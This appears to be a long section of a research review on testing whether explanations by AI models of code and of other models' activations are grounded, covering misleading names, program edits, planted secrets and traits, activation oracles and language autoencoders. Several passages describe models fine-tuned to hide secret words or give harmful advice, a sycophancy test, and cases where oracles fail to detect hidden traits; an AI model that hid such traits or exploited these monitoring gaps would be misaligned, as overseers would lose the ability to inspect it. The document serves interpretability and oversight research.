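*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, gives an example in which the parameter names vary in how misleading they are. An AI model describing the code for a rain effect kept giving the wrong upper limit for a range of values. It did so about 87% of the time when the parameters were named `max` and `min`, about 57% with `upper` and `lower`, about 20% with `range` and `offset`, and less often still with neutral names. The error rate rose with how strongly the names suggested limits, which is better evidence that the names caused the mistake than a single comparison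 would be. The researchers also found that the surrounding rain-effect code was not responsible.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared how well AI models and people predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. It tested seven small models on the same 20 functions used in an earlier experiment with 50 computer science students. The table shows the accuracy of the best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and of the most experienced students.

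| Names | Best model | Most experienced students |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 40% |
| Meaningless | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading | 52% | 56% |

If the test had only removed names, the model would have seemed not to depend on them. Most of its loss with misleading names came from JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell from 70% to 65%.

The students' improvement could easily be chance, since they gave 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones. If the improvement is real, it may be because students who noticed that a name didn't fit traced the code more carefully. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

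The models' confidence did not indicate which answers the misleading names had made wrong. On a separate set of 50 tasks, the researchers compared how confident the models were in their wrong answers when the names were misleading and when they were meaningless. Misleading names raised this confidence on 24 tasks and lowered it on 26.

A larger model can understand what code does and still repeat a wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026, mainly on a program that lays out a network by making its points repel each other. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`, then used a tool to make the code hard to read. Claude kept wrong names in all eight baseline runs when it reconstructed a readable version. Yet in 15 of 17 runs with wrong names, it also described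 the operation correctly in a comment. For example, the name `attraction` might appear next to a comment about the strength of repulsion.

In nine further runs, Guzmán Lorenzo told Claude to check the names, sometimes warning that they might be deliberately wrong. Claude kept the wrong names in all nine. When Claude was told to write a fresh implementation instead, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. Claude also corrected wrong names when the original code was readable, although this rests on a few single runs.

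Keeping the names may have been a sensible reading of the task, since someone restoring damaged code might keep every name that survived. The comments suggest that Claude had followed the mathematics, so a grader who looked only at the names would have underestimated its understanding. The evidence is limited to two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo was the only person who scored the comments and knew which names were wrong while doing so.

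### The same names with different behaviour

Changing a program's behaviour avoids the objection about names, because the names stay as the programmer wrote them. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, give an example of why this is useful. They asked a language model to explain a Java method called `binomialCoefficient` and predict its output. The model recognized the formula for the number of ways to choose 2 things from 3 and answered 3. After they scrambled the names and added irrelevant code, the model worked through the program line by line and again answered 3.

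Both answers are correct, so checking accuracy can't distinguish the two routes, but changing the method's behaviour could. The running result originally starts at 1. If it started at 2, the method would return 6, but a model that relied on the formula would still output 3.

Khatib and colleagues' experiments from February 2026 are the most direct application of this idea to explanations. The researchers edited programs by removing, repeating or moving a statement, changing a value, or changing an operator. Besides using the human-written programs described earlier, they tested GPT-4 on 324 edits to 12 programs it had helped to write. Its summaries reflected 76.5% of the edits to single functions but only 17.3% of those to programs that run several tasks at once.

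This decline includes both outdated claims and omissions. In one program, a function called `find` follows links from an item until it reaches one that links to itself. The researchers reversed the test for stopping, but GPT-4 still described the original rule. In other cases, GPT-4's summaries didn't mention the detail that changed. Khatib and colleagues counted both as failures because their graders had to identify the edit by comparing the summaries from before and after it. Summaries of long programs leave out more, so omissions probably explain part of the decline.

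An evaluator can separate these failures by labeling each explanation as updated, outdated or missing the relevant detail. Suppose 100 edits produce 60 updated explanations, 10 outdated ones and 30 that omit the detail. The explanations reflect only 60% of the edits, but 86% of the claims about the edited details (60 of 70) are grounded. A follow-up question about the edited line would move most of the omissions into one of the other two groups.

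### Changing the rules of the language

Another way to change a program's behaviour without editing it is to change what its symbols mean. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models programs in a small version of C, with a formal rulebook defining every operation. One version of the rulebook swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". Another replaced the familiar symbols with ones from a rare ancient script. The models had to predict the final values of each program's variables.

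Both versions require a model to consult the rulebook, but only the exchanged meanings conflict with what it already knows. If a model does worse with exchanged meanings than with unfamiliar symbols, the difference roughly measures how strongly prior knowledge influences its answers. The table gives accuracy for one of the two rulebook styles used.

| Model and programs | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
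|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short human-written | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini, short human-written | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini, short human-written | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step, short human-written | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long computer-generated | 69% | 26% | 49% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Before the main test, Thimmaiah and colleagues had the models match formal rules to plain-English descriptions. Most did so almost perfectly, so they could evidently read the rules. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 26% to 78% with the usual meanings, but with exchanged meanings its accuracy fell from 6% to 2%.

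A strong model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro can override its prior knowledge on short programs, which had a median length of 19 lines. On the computer-generated programs, which had a median of 794 lines, Gemini did much worse with exchanged meanings than with unfamiliar symbols. An evaluator who used only short programs would have missed this difference.

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (October 2026), Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked whether the task was too hard. The models only had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. The researchers paired each working program with broken copies, such as one that divided by zero. Open models still did especially badly when the rules changed.

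Redefining `+` is artificial, and a model might think the rule is a mistake. But real software projects sometimes give a familiar symbol or function an unusual meaning and document it. A test of explanations could supply such a project's documentation and check whether the model's explanation follows it.

### Building the edited programs

The evaluator should run both versions of the program before asking for any explanations, because some edits that look important don't change what the program does. In the binary search, replacing `items[mid] < target` with `items[mid] <= target` has no effect, because the function has already returned if the two are equal. Software testers call the edited program an *equivalent mutant*. An explainer that gives the same account as before is right, but a grader who had not run the code might mark it wrong.

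The choice of inputs matters too. Searching [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] for 5 gives the same result before and after someone reverses the comparison, so matching outputs don't prove that behaviour stayed the same, though a single different output proves that it changed. Rong and colleagues ran each disguised program on the benchmark's own tests and kept it only if its behaviour matched the original's. For renaming, Shen and colleagues added a stronger check, confirming that the two versions had identical structure apart from the names. They also left out programs that look things up by name while running, since renaming can break them.

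Each edited version should differ from the original in one respect. In the `binomialCoefficient` example, the researchers changed the names, added irrelevant code and altered the control flow all at once, so nobody can tell which change made the model trace the program. Similarly, if someone reverses the comparison in `binary_search` but leaves a comment saying that the list must be ascending, the test measures the influence of both the comment and the name. The evaluator can keep the comment deliberately or remove it from both versions.

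The edit should also look deliberate. Changing `low <= high` to `low < high` makes the search miss some values, such as 3 and 9 in the list [1, 3, 5, 7, 9]. An explainer might notice this, assume it is a typing error and describe the routine the programmer seems to have intended. The grader would then record that the explainer had missed the edit. A programmer might want a search of descending lists, so the explainer has less reason to correct that edit silently. Asking what the code does exactly as written, including any errors, also helps.

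Misleading names can also reveal that the model is being tested. When Guzmán Lorenzo replaced all the names in the simulation with engineering terms such as `inductance`, Claude corrected them in every run. But it kept `combustion`, an equally unsuitable name, when the names around it had no common theme. A consistent set of names from the wrong field may have alerted Claude that something was wrong.

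Finally, the edited program may just be harder. The rare symbols in Thimmaiah and colleagues' test took more tokens than ordinary ones, which raised the median length of the long programs from about 9,000 tokens to 19,000. Marinov and colleagues avoided this by choosing symbols that each take a single token.

An edit that changes a program's behaviour may also make the program harder to explain. The evaluator can check for this by also testing the edited program with neutral names. Suppose an explainer correctly describes 92 of 100 edited programs with neutral names, but only 70 of the same 100 with their original, familiar names. The 8 errors with neutral names indicate how hard the edited code is to explain. The familiar names account for the 22 additional errors, since the code is otherwise identical.

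## Changing the model being explained

Changing one character can reverse what a program does, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called *weights*. Researchers therefore usually alter a target model by training it further. They teach it a secret word, an unusual goal or facts about people who don't exist, and then check whether an explainer can report what they added. They can also change the target's internal state without changing its weights. For example, if the target processes the same sentence after two different prompts, its activations on that sentence will differ.

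The added property must be one that the explainer couldn't guess and that the visible text doesn't reveal. The evaluator also has to check that the target acquired the property and that the activations given to the explainer contain it. The last check is the hardest, but a low score is difficult to interpret without it.

### Invented people in three versions

PersonaQA, the invented-people test by Li and colleagues, covers 72 people with six facts each: a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 short biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned target models on these texts. They made three versions of PersonaQA. For each one, the table gives an example and the accuracy of a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data, with Llama 3 as the target.

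| Version | Name | Country | Favourite sport | Correct country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket | 72% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing | 3% |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | 0% |

During the test, the target's only input is "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer receives the target's activations and completes a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

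In the shuffled version, an explainer that relies on names should give a specific wrong answer, here Pakistan. Li and colleagues checked for this by scoring the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled targets against the old, stereotyped facts. The answers matched the stereotyped country 94% of the time, higher than the 72% for targets that had learned the stereotyped facts. Teaching a target those facts therefore apparently added nothing the verbalizer could use.

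The zero in the last row is harder to interpret. The target had learned its invented facts reasonably well. When Li and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it named the right country 86% of the time, but the right board game only 50% of the time. That sentence makes the target retrieve the country, though. The verbalizer read activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't, so the country may never have been in them. The verbalizer also had to produce "Veloria", a word it had never encountered.

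Li and colleagues looked for the missing information with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Probes need many examples of each answer, so the researchers made a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible answers per fact. They trained the probe on 160 people and tested it on the other 40. Its accuracy averaged 25% over the six facts, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. The activations therefore contained some of the information, but not much that a simple classifier could find. A verbalizer that had first learned the facts about the 160 people averaged 24% on the other 40.

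### When only the verbalizer has learned the facts

Li and colleagues also reversed the test. They used a verbalizer that had learned about the invented people and, as the target, an ordinary Llama 3 that had never encountered them. An accurate description of this target would contain none of the invented facts, so the verbalizer should have scored zero, but it gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Patchscopes gave the invented answer 24% to 50% of the time when the model doing the reading had learned the same facts.

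These percentages don't measure how well the verbalizers remembered each person. Each fact had at most ten possible answers, so a random choice would often be right, and Patchscopes had one attempt for every layer. But even a lucky guess of "Zephyrball" can't have come from a target that was never trained on the word. A better measure of confabulation would be how often the verbalizer named *any* invented sport, right or wrong.

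The reverse test also serves as a baseline for the first test. The tuned verbalizer averaged 24% when the target had learned the facts and 27% when it hadn't. Patchscopes averaged 35% and 37%. The comparison is rough because the first test used only people the verbalizer had not learned about, but the results give no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

Li and colleagues suggest building future tests from questions that the target and the verbalizer's underlying model answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, the answer probably came from the activations.

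### Activation oracles on altered models

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about activation oracles. They rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people because the original data wasn't public. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with a fully trained oracle, and oracles reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Stereotypes can't explain these scores, since the researchers had shuffled the facts and the input text contained only a name.

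The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer's training | LatentQA data | LatentQA data, yes-or-no questions and predicting nearby text |
| Target models | Two with about 8 billion parameters | Three open models with 8 to 70 billion, and Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| How the target learned the facts | Predicting the text of biographies and interviews | Writing a biography or interview when given a name |
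| Activations read | Results averaged over layers 1 to 15 | One layer, about halfway through the model |
| Question | A phrase to complete | A direct question |
| Scoring | The answer must appear in the first 20 tokens | Accepts some synonyms, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey" |

The verbalizer's training matters. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on LatentQA data did poorly, and it improved mostly after Karvonen and colleagues added the other tasks, especially predicting nearby text. The layer probably matters too. Their oracles did much worse with activations from the first tenth of the model, and Li and colleagues' averages include layers that early. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, since an older kind of verbalizer recovered almost nothing and a more broadly trained kind recovered a little.

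Karvonen and colleagues give a reason why even a good oracle might score low on this test. Their target models answered over 80% of direct questions about the invented people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where guessing would score 50%. Facts that a model can use in only one format may be hard to find in its activations. Surprisingly, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did.

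Guessing popular sports and foods can also raise the score by a few points. An evaluator can measure this increase by scoring each answer against a different person's facts.

Secret words are harder to guess than sports, but the oracle's 21% score on the secret-word test depends heavily on which activations it gets. An oracle trained only on LatentQA data scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% with only the activation from the token that marks the start of the model's reply. A researcher who tried only the first setting might have concluded that the oracle couldn't read the secret at all. In a real investigation, nobody would know the right answer, so researchers couldn't find the best setting by trial and error.

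Asking each question several times and keeping only the questions with consistent answers makes the results more reliable. In a version of this test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions remained. Agreement among repeated answers is not generally evidence of grounding, because an explainer can repeat a stereotype every time. It helps here because there is no stereotype about the secret words for the oracle to repeat.

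Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles could reveal an unwanted goal. They fine-tuned models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The target then wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, and the oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on this prompt. An AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning was about. Its guesses averaged 2 out of 5, so it typically identified the topic but not that the advice was harmful. An earlier method based on activations did equally well. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of the models misbehaved only on their narrow topic.

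### The same text in models with different secrets

The clearest evidence that a verbalizer can read something besides the text comes from giving several altered models the same prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (September 2026) used models that hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts asked for the hidden word but contained none of the three. The researchers had not trained the verbalizers or tuned their settings on the altered models.

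At positions where the text was identical, descriptions of a model contained its own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's secret word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because inverting the same text would give the same answer for all three models. A habit of saying "moon" can't explain it either, because "moon" would then also appear in descriptions of the "ship" and "snow" models. Most descriptions didn't contain the model's secret word, but when it did appear, it almost certainly came from the activations.

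This design is the closest equivalent to changing `<` to `>` in a search routine. It changes only the part that the question is about and leaves everything a reader can see the same.

### The same words in different internal states

Researchers can make a similar comparison without retraining the target. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B logic and arithmetic problems in complete and incomplete versions. For example, one prompt gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 phrases from the model's written reasoning that don't reveal which version it was working on, such as "That means we only need to". They then inserted the words from the complete version into the model's reasoning about the incomplete one, and asked an oracle whether the model was missing information.

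| Prompt | Source of the words | Oracle said information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and last rows have identical words but different internal states. The oracle gave both the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs, and at most once identified what was missing. The 78% in the middle row can't have come only from the missing information, because the rate fell to 57% when the words changed and the information was still missing. Without the last row, the 78% might have looked like success.

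The sample is small, with 54 phrases from 25 pairs of problems. The researchers also didn't show that the activations contained the answer. The target's activations must have differed, because the preceding text differed, but a few neutral words may carry little information about whether a problem is solvable. A probe that could tell the two states apart would have shown that the information was there. Counting only "yes" and "no" may also hide a difference, as it did in Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy test.

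In another test, the target had to answer arithmetic problems immediately, without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 for problems whose answers were −8,369, 909, 2,408 and 138. The target may not have been able to solve such problems immediately, but the oracle did no better on 1 + 1.

In the edited-reasoning test, Jakkli and colleagues kept the words at one point fixed and changed the reasoning before them. They started with cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the target was about to reconsider, then put a different mistake earlier in the target's reasoning so that it would reconsider for a different reason. Many edits failed because the target no longer reconsidered or reconsidered for an unrelated reason, which left 15 usable cases.

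| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed to the new reason | 8 |
| Stayed the same | 5 |
| Changed to a wrong reason | 2 |

In one case, the target used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the oracle's explanation mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version, the target checked the last digit instead, and the explanation described the target as uncertain "beyond the last digit". In both versions, the oracle received activations only from the full stop and the word "Wait".

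The change shows that the oracle's answer depended on the activations. But the words "units digit" appeared just before the full stop, and in all eight successes the oracle repeated a word from that position. Text inversion would produce this result, but so would accurate reading, because people and models often reconsider what they have just written. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could put the mistake several sentences earlier and fill the space before "Wait" with unrelated text.

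Oracles did better in some other tests by the same researchers. They detected the slight push towards the concept of a pirate, and they predicted words near an activation better than a language model that saw only the words the activations came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, oracles scored 0.38 for the next words and 0.45 for the previous ones, while the language model scored 0.30 and 0.20. Predicting the previous words is text inversion, so the result confirms that oracles read activations, but not that they read the target's conclusions.

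### Oracles built on the model they inspect

In most of these tests, researchers build the oracle from the original model and use it to inspect altered copies. But someone investigating a suspicious model may not have the original. Two studies found that building the oracle from the suspicious model makes the oracle worse at finding what is hidden in the model, even though it is trained on exactly the activations it has to read.

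In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from each altered copy. The table gives results for models that were trained only on the secret-word game and would give clues.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
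|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These scores average over several kinds of prompt. In one kind, the target writes a clue, so an oracle could work out the word from the clue alone. However, the oracle trained on the original model also did well when the target wrote uninformative text. For models that refused to give clues, all the oracles did worse and their scores differed less.

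The failing oracles still contained the information. A linear probe on an oracle's own activations identified the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training from a group of middle layers, the hidden word became more likely again. They also trained a target to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble reading "leaf" but could read "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model showed the reverse.

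Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect with traits that aren't secret, using small models that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. An oracle built on an Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in other models, even though the researchers had trained those models in different ways. But it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built on an ordinary model did. An oracle built on a submarine model had trouble detecting the submarine fixation instead.

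One might suppose that an oracle inherits its model's reluctance to reveal a secret, but that wouldn't explain a failure to mention Italian food. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that oracles learn to ignore whatever is always present. Roughly, the activation for a prompt *x* is

*h*(*x*) = *m* + *d*(*x*),

where *m* is the model's average activation and *d*(*x*) is what the particular prompt adds. The questions in an oracle's training are about the prompt, so the oracle learns to use *d*(*x*) and disregard *m*. If the model has a trait, its activations contain a third part:

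*h*(*x*) = *m* + *t*(*x*) + *d*(*x*).

The trait's part, *t*(*x*), may be stronger on prompts about food, but it is present throughout the oracle's training and no correct answer mentions it, so the oracle learns to disregard it too. An oracle built on the original model never learned to disregard it, so the trait stands out. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than a demonstrated mechanism.

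This limits what a planted-property test can show. If researchers plant a secret in a model and then read it with an oracle built on the model from before the planting, they have tested the easiest case. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend also reporting how an oracle performs when it is built on the model under study. They note that their own test is a worst case, because their models fully expressed the trait before the oracle's training began.

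### Explaining an untrained network

The most drastic way to change a target model is to replace its weights with random numbers, which removes all the structure it learned in training. If a method explains the random model just as convincingly, its explanations of the trained model don't depend on that structure.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this control well known in 2018 by applying it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. They randomized the classifier's weights layer by layer and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Those maps looked sensible because they followed the outlines of objects, much like the output of a simple edge detector. Other methods passed the test because their maps changed with the weights.

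More recent work applies the control to *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list it has learned. A one-pass labeller then describes each feature based on texts in which it is active, for example as "mentions of legal contracts". Researchers score each label by testing how well another AI model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained language models with randomized ones of many sizes. In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

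A random network still receives real text, and different words still produce different activations. A feature that is active on one particular word is easy to label, and the label can be correct. The label can even be artifact-grounded, since a different feature would have received a different one. But it would be a mistake to treat the label as a discovery about what the model learned, so Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomized networks and measures of how abstract a feature is.

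Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders built on a trained model did significantly better than those built on a random one on most measures that use known answers. The differences were especially clear in detecting a given property from a few features and in removing a misleading association from a classifier. Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because even an ordinary probe does much worse on a random network, which leaves less for the autoencoder to find.

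In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. This tests whether the autoencoder's own learning contributes anything.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
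| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The researchers also made artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of these features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features. A later section discusses this problem in natural language autoencoders, whose training also rewards reconstruction.

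Random weights are less informative as a control for verbalizers. A verbalizer trained on normal activations has never received anything like those of a random network, so it might produce nonsense for that reason alone. A drop in its score would therefore be weak evidence that it normally reads learned structure. A fluent account of an untrained network's intentions would be more useful evidence, because it could only be a confabulation.

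### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

An evaluator plants a property in a model so that they know the correct answer, but the result is useful only if explainers identify planted properties about as well as natural ones. There are reasons to expect they don't, and the test could either overstate or understate how well explainers identify natural properties.

Planted properties may be too easy to read, because training on one narrow topic can shift a model's activations in the same direction on almost every prompt. Jakkli and colleagues compare this shift to the fixed push in their pirate experiment. An oracle that detects it may not detect a tendency that the model acquired gradually along with thousands of others. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. For the secret-word models, these conversations made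 up 90% of the data. They still describe their tests as simplified and narrow, and say that realistic training changes a model in richer ways.

Planted facts may also be too hard to read. Karvonen and colleagues' targets could answer open questions about invented people but showed almost no knowledge of the same facts when asked yes-or-no questions. A model trained on millions of documents that mention France doesn't have this trouble with France's capital. A low score on PersonaQA may therefore underestimate how well a verbalizer reads knowledge the target acquired normally.

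The prompt matters for both kinds of property. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked secret-word models about something unrelated to the game, none of their oracles recovered the word, including those built on the original model. The secret was evidently easier to find when the prompt made it relevant. Someone looking for a natural tendency may not know which prompts would bring it out.

Natural traits also lack a clean "before" model. If a trait emerged during the first stage of training, or developed gradually over several later stages, no earlier version has the same abilities without the trait. An investigator then can't subtract the earlier model's activations from the later model's, and has to build the oracle on a model that already has the trait, the case where oracles did worst.

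One compromise is to use behaviour that a model already shows and that a prompt can switch on and off. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 questions on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer when the user hinted at a preference. They hadn't trained the model to do this, but they could check whether the hint mattered by removing it. This is the sycophancy test on which an oracle's AUC was only 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its training examples, so it may only have memorized them. An evaluator would need to show that a probe can find the information in new examples before attributing the low score to the oracle.

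## Checking the individual claims in an explanation

The tests so far score an explainer over many artifacts. Someone reading a single explanation needs to know which of its claims come from the artifact, since others may be invented. Lek and colleagues give an example from a natural language autoencoder for a small Qwen model. The model was processing text that gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as his real name. The autoencoder's description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it supplied three wrong ones: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames slightly resemble Grizzell, so even the wrong names may partly come from the activation.

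Natural language autoencoders are useful for studying this mixture because they score every description. The score measures how well another model can recover the activation from the description, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the description is true.

### How the score works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced these systems in May 2026. Each system starts with two copies of the target model, one used as a verbalizer and the other as a reconstructor. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's own vector would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer the activation came from, takes only this description as input and outputs a vector.

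Training makes the two vectors as similar as possible. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, both scaled to length 1, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The usual summary is the *fraction of variance explained*,

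FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These formulas don't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prepared both models with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the source text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from this style. The descriptions stayed readable, but their form and some of their recurring patterns come from another model's guesses.

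In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much those guesses matter by asking Claude for false ones. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary summaries and the other on summaries full of deliberate falsehoods. The autoencoders' FVEs were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. But a judge model rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as true of the text, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

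One possible reason is that a few true words supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained only on the final paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims may vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn. For example, if a verbalizer always invents a certain kind of book title for texts about exercise, the reconstructor can use that false title as evidence that the text is about exercise.

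Training removed text that carried no information. When Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it only used up space. However, training may not remove a false claim that varies with the activation.

### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and checked them against the source. The examples below come from a passage on Korean history. Zhang and Turner report the percentages.

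| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | It mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, but in smaller open models it rose. The share of true claims from Zhang and Turner's normally trained autoencoder fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

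Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence is a reasonable way to filter out random errors. It helps less against a consistent bias, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and a biased verbalizer can repeat the same mistake at each one.

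Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and reran the reconstructor. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were noisy for individual texts, so they describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any one claim.

### Useful descriptions made of false claims

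Lek and colleagues' result from the first section covers the released autoencoders for four open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% of claims for Gemma-3-27B, the lowest share, and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, the highest. These claims took up 55% to 75% of the descriptions' tokens. When they retrained autoencoders for three models with the standard method, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

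The descriptions were also becoming more informative. A description might help a reader only by giving away the topic, so Lek and colleagues compared each one with a near miss. Suppose one text says "Alice lent Bob a book" and another says "Bob lent Alice a book". The question is "Who lent the book?" A judge model answers it for the first text, once with that text's own description and once with the other text's. The measure, which they call separation, is

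log [*p*(right answer | matched description) / *p*(right answer | near-miss description)].

If both descriptions say only that somebody lent a book, the two probabilities are equal and the separation is zero. If the judge gives "Alice" 80% with the matched description and 20% with the near miss, the separation is log 4, or about 1.4.

Across 658 pairs of texts, the average separation was between 0.6 and 1.1 before reinforcement learning, depending on the model, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. A separation of 2.4 means the right answer is typically about 11 times as probable with the matched description as with the near miss. So the descriptions contained information about the particular text, and training increased the amount.

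The judge was still often unsure. With no description, it was at chance between the two answers. Late in training, a matched description raised the right answer's average log-probability by 0.31 to 0.49, which corresponds to a typical probability of 68% to 82%. The real pairs were also less alike than the Alice and Bob sentences. Lek and colleagues paired each text with a similarly worded one from the same dataset, so the two could differ in many ways besides the answer.

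Denamganaï's line-ups, described in the section on withholding the artifact, used alternatives closer to the true account and gave a less favourable result. For the Qwen autoencoder, automated readers given the descriptions or the activations closed 58% to 74% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score when identifying which conversation an account described. When the alternatives were accounts with altered claims, the AI judge reading the descriptions closed only 12% of the gap. Readers that used the reconstructor to score each account closed about 18%, but they showed no significant gain once Denamganaï paraphrased the true account. A description can therefore be good evidence of which text the model was reading even when it is poor evidence about any one fact in it.

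### Flipping one claim at a time

Deleting a claim removes everything it conveys. If an evaluator deletes "the text mentions a king named Jungjong", the reconstructor loses both the name and the hint that the text is about Korean royalty. To test the name alone, the evaluator can replace it with another Korean king's name.

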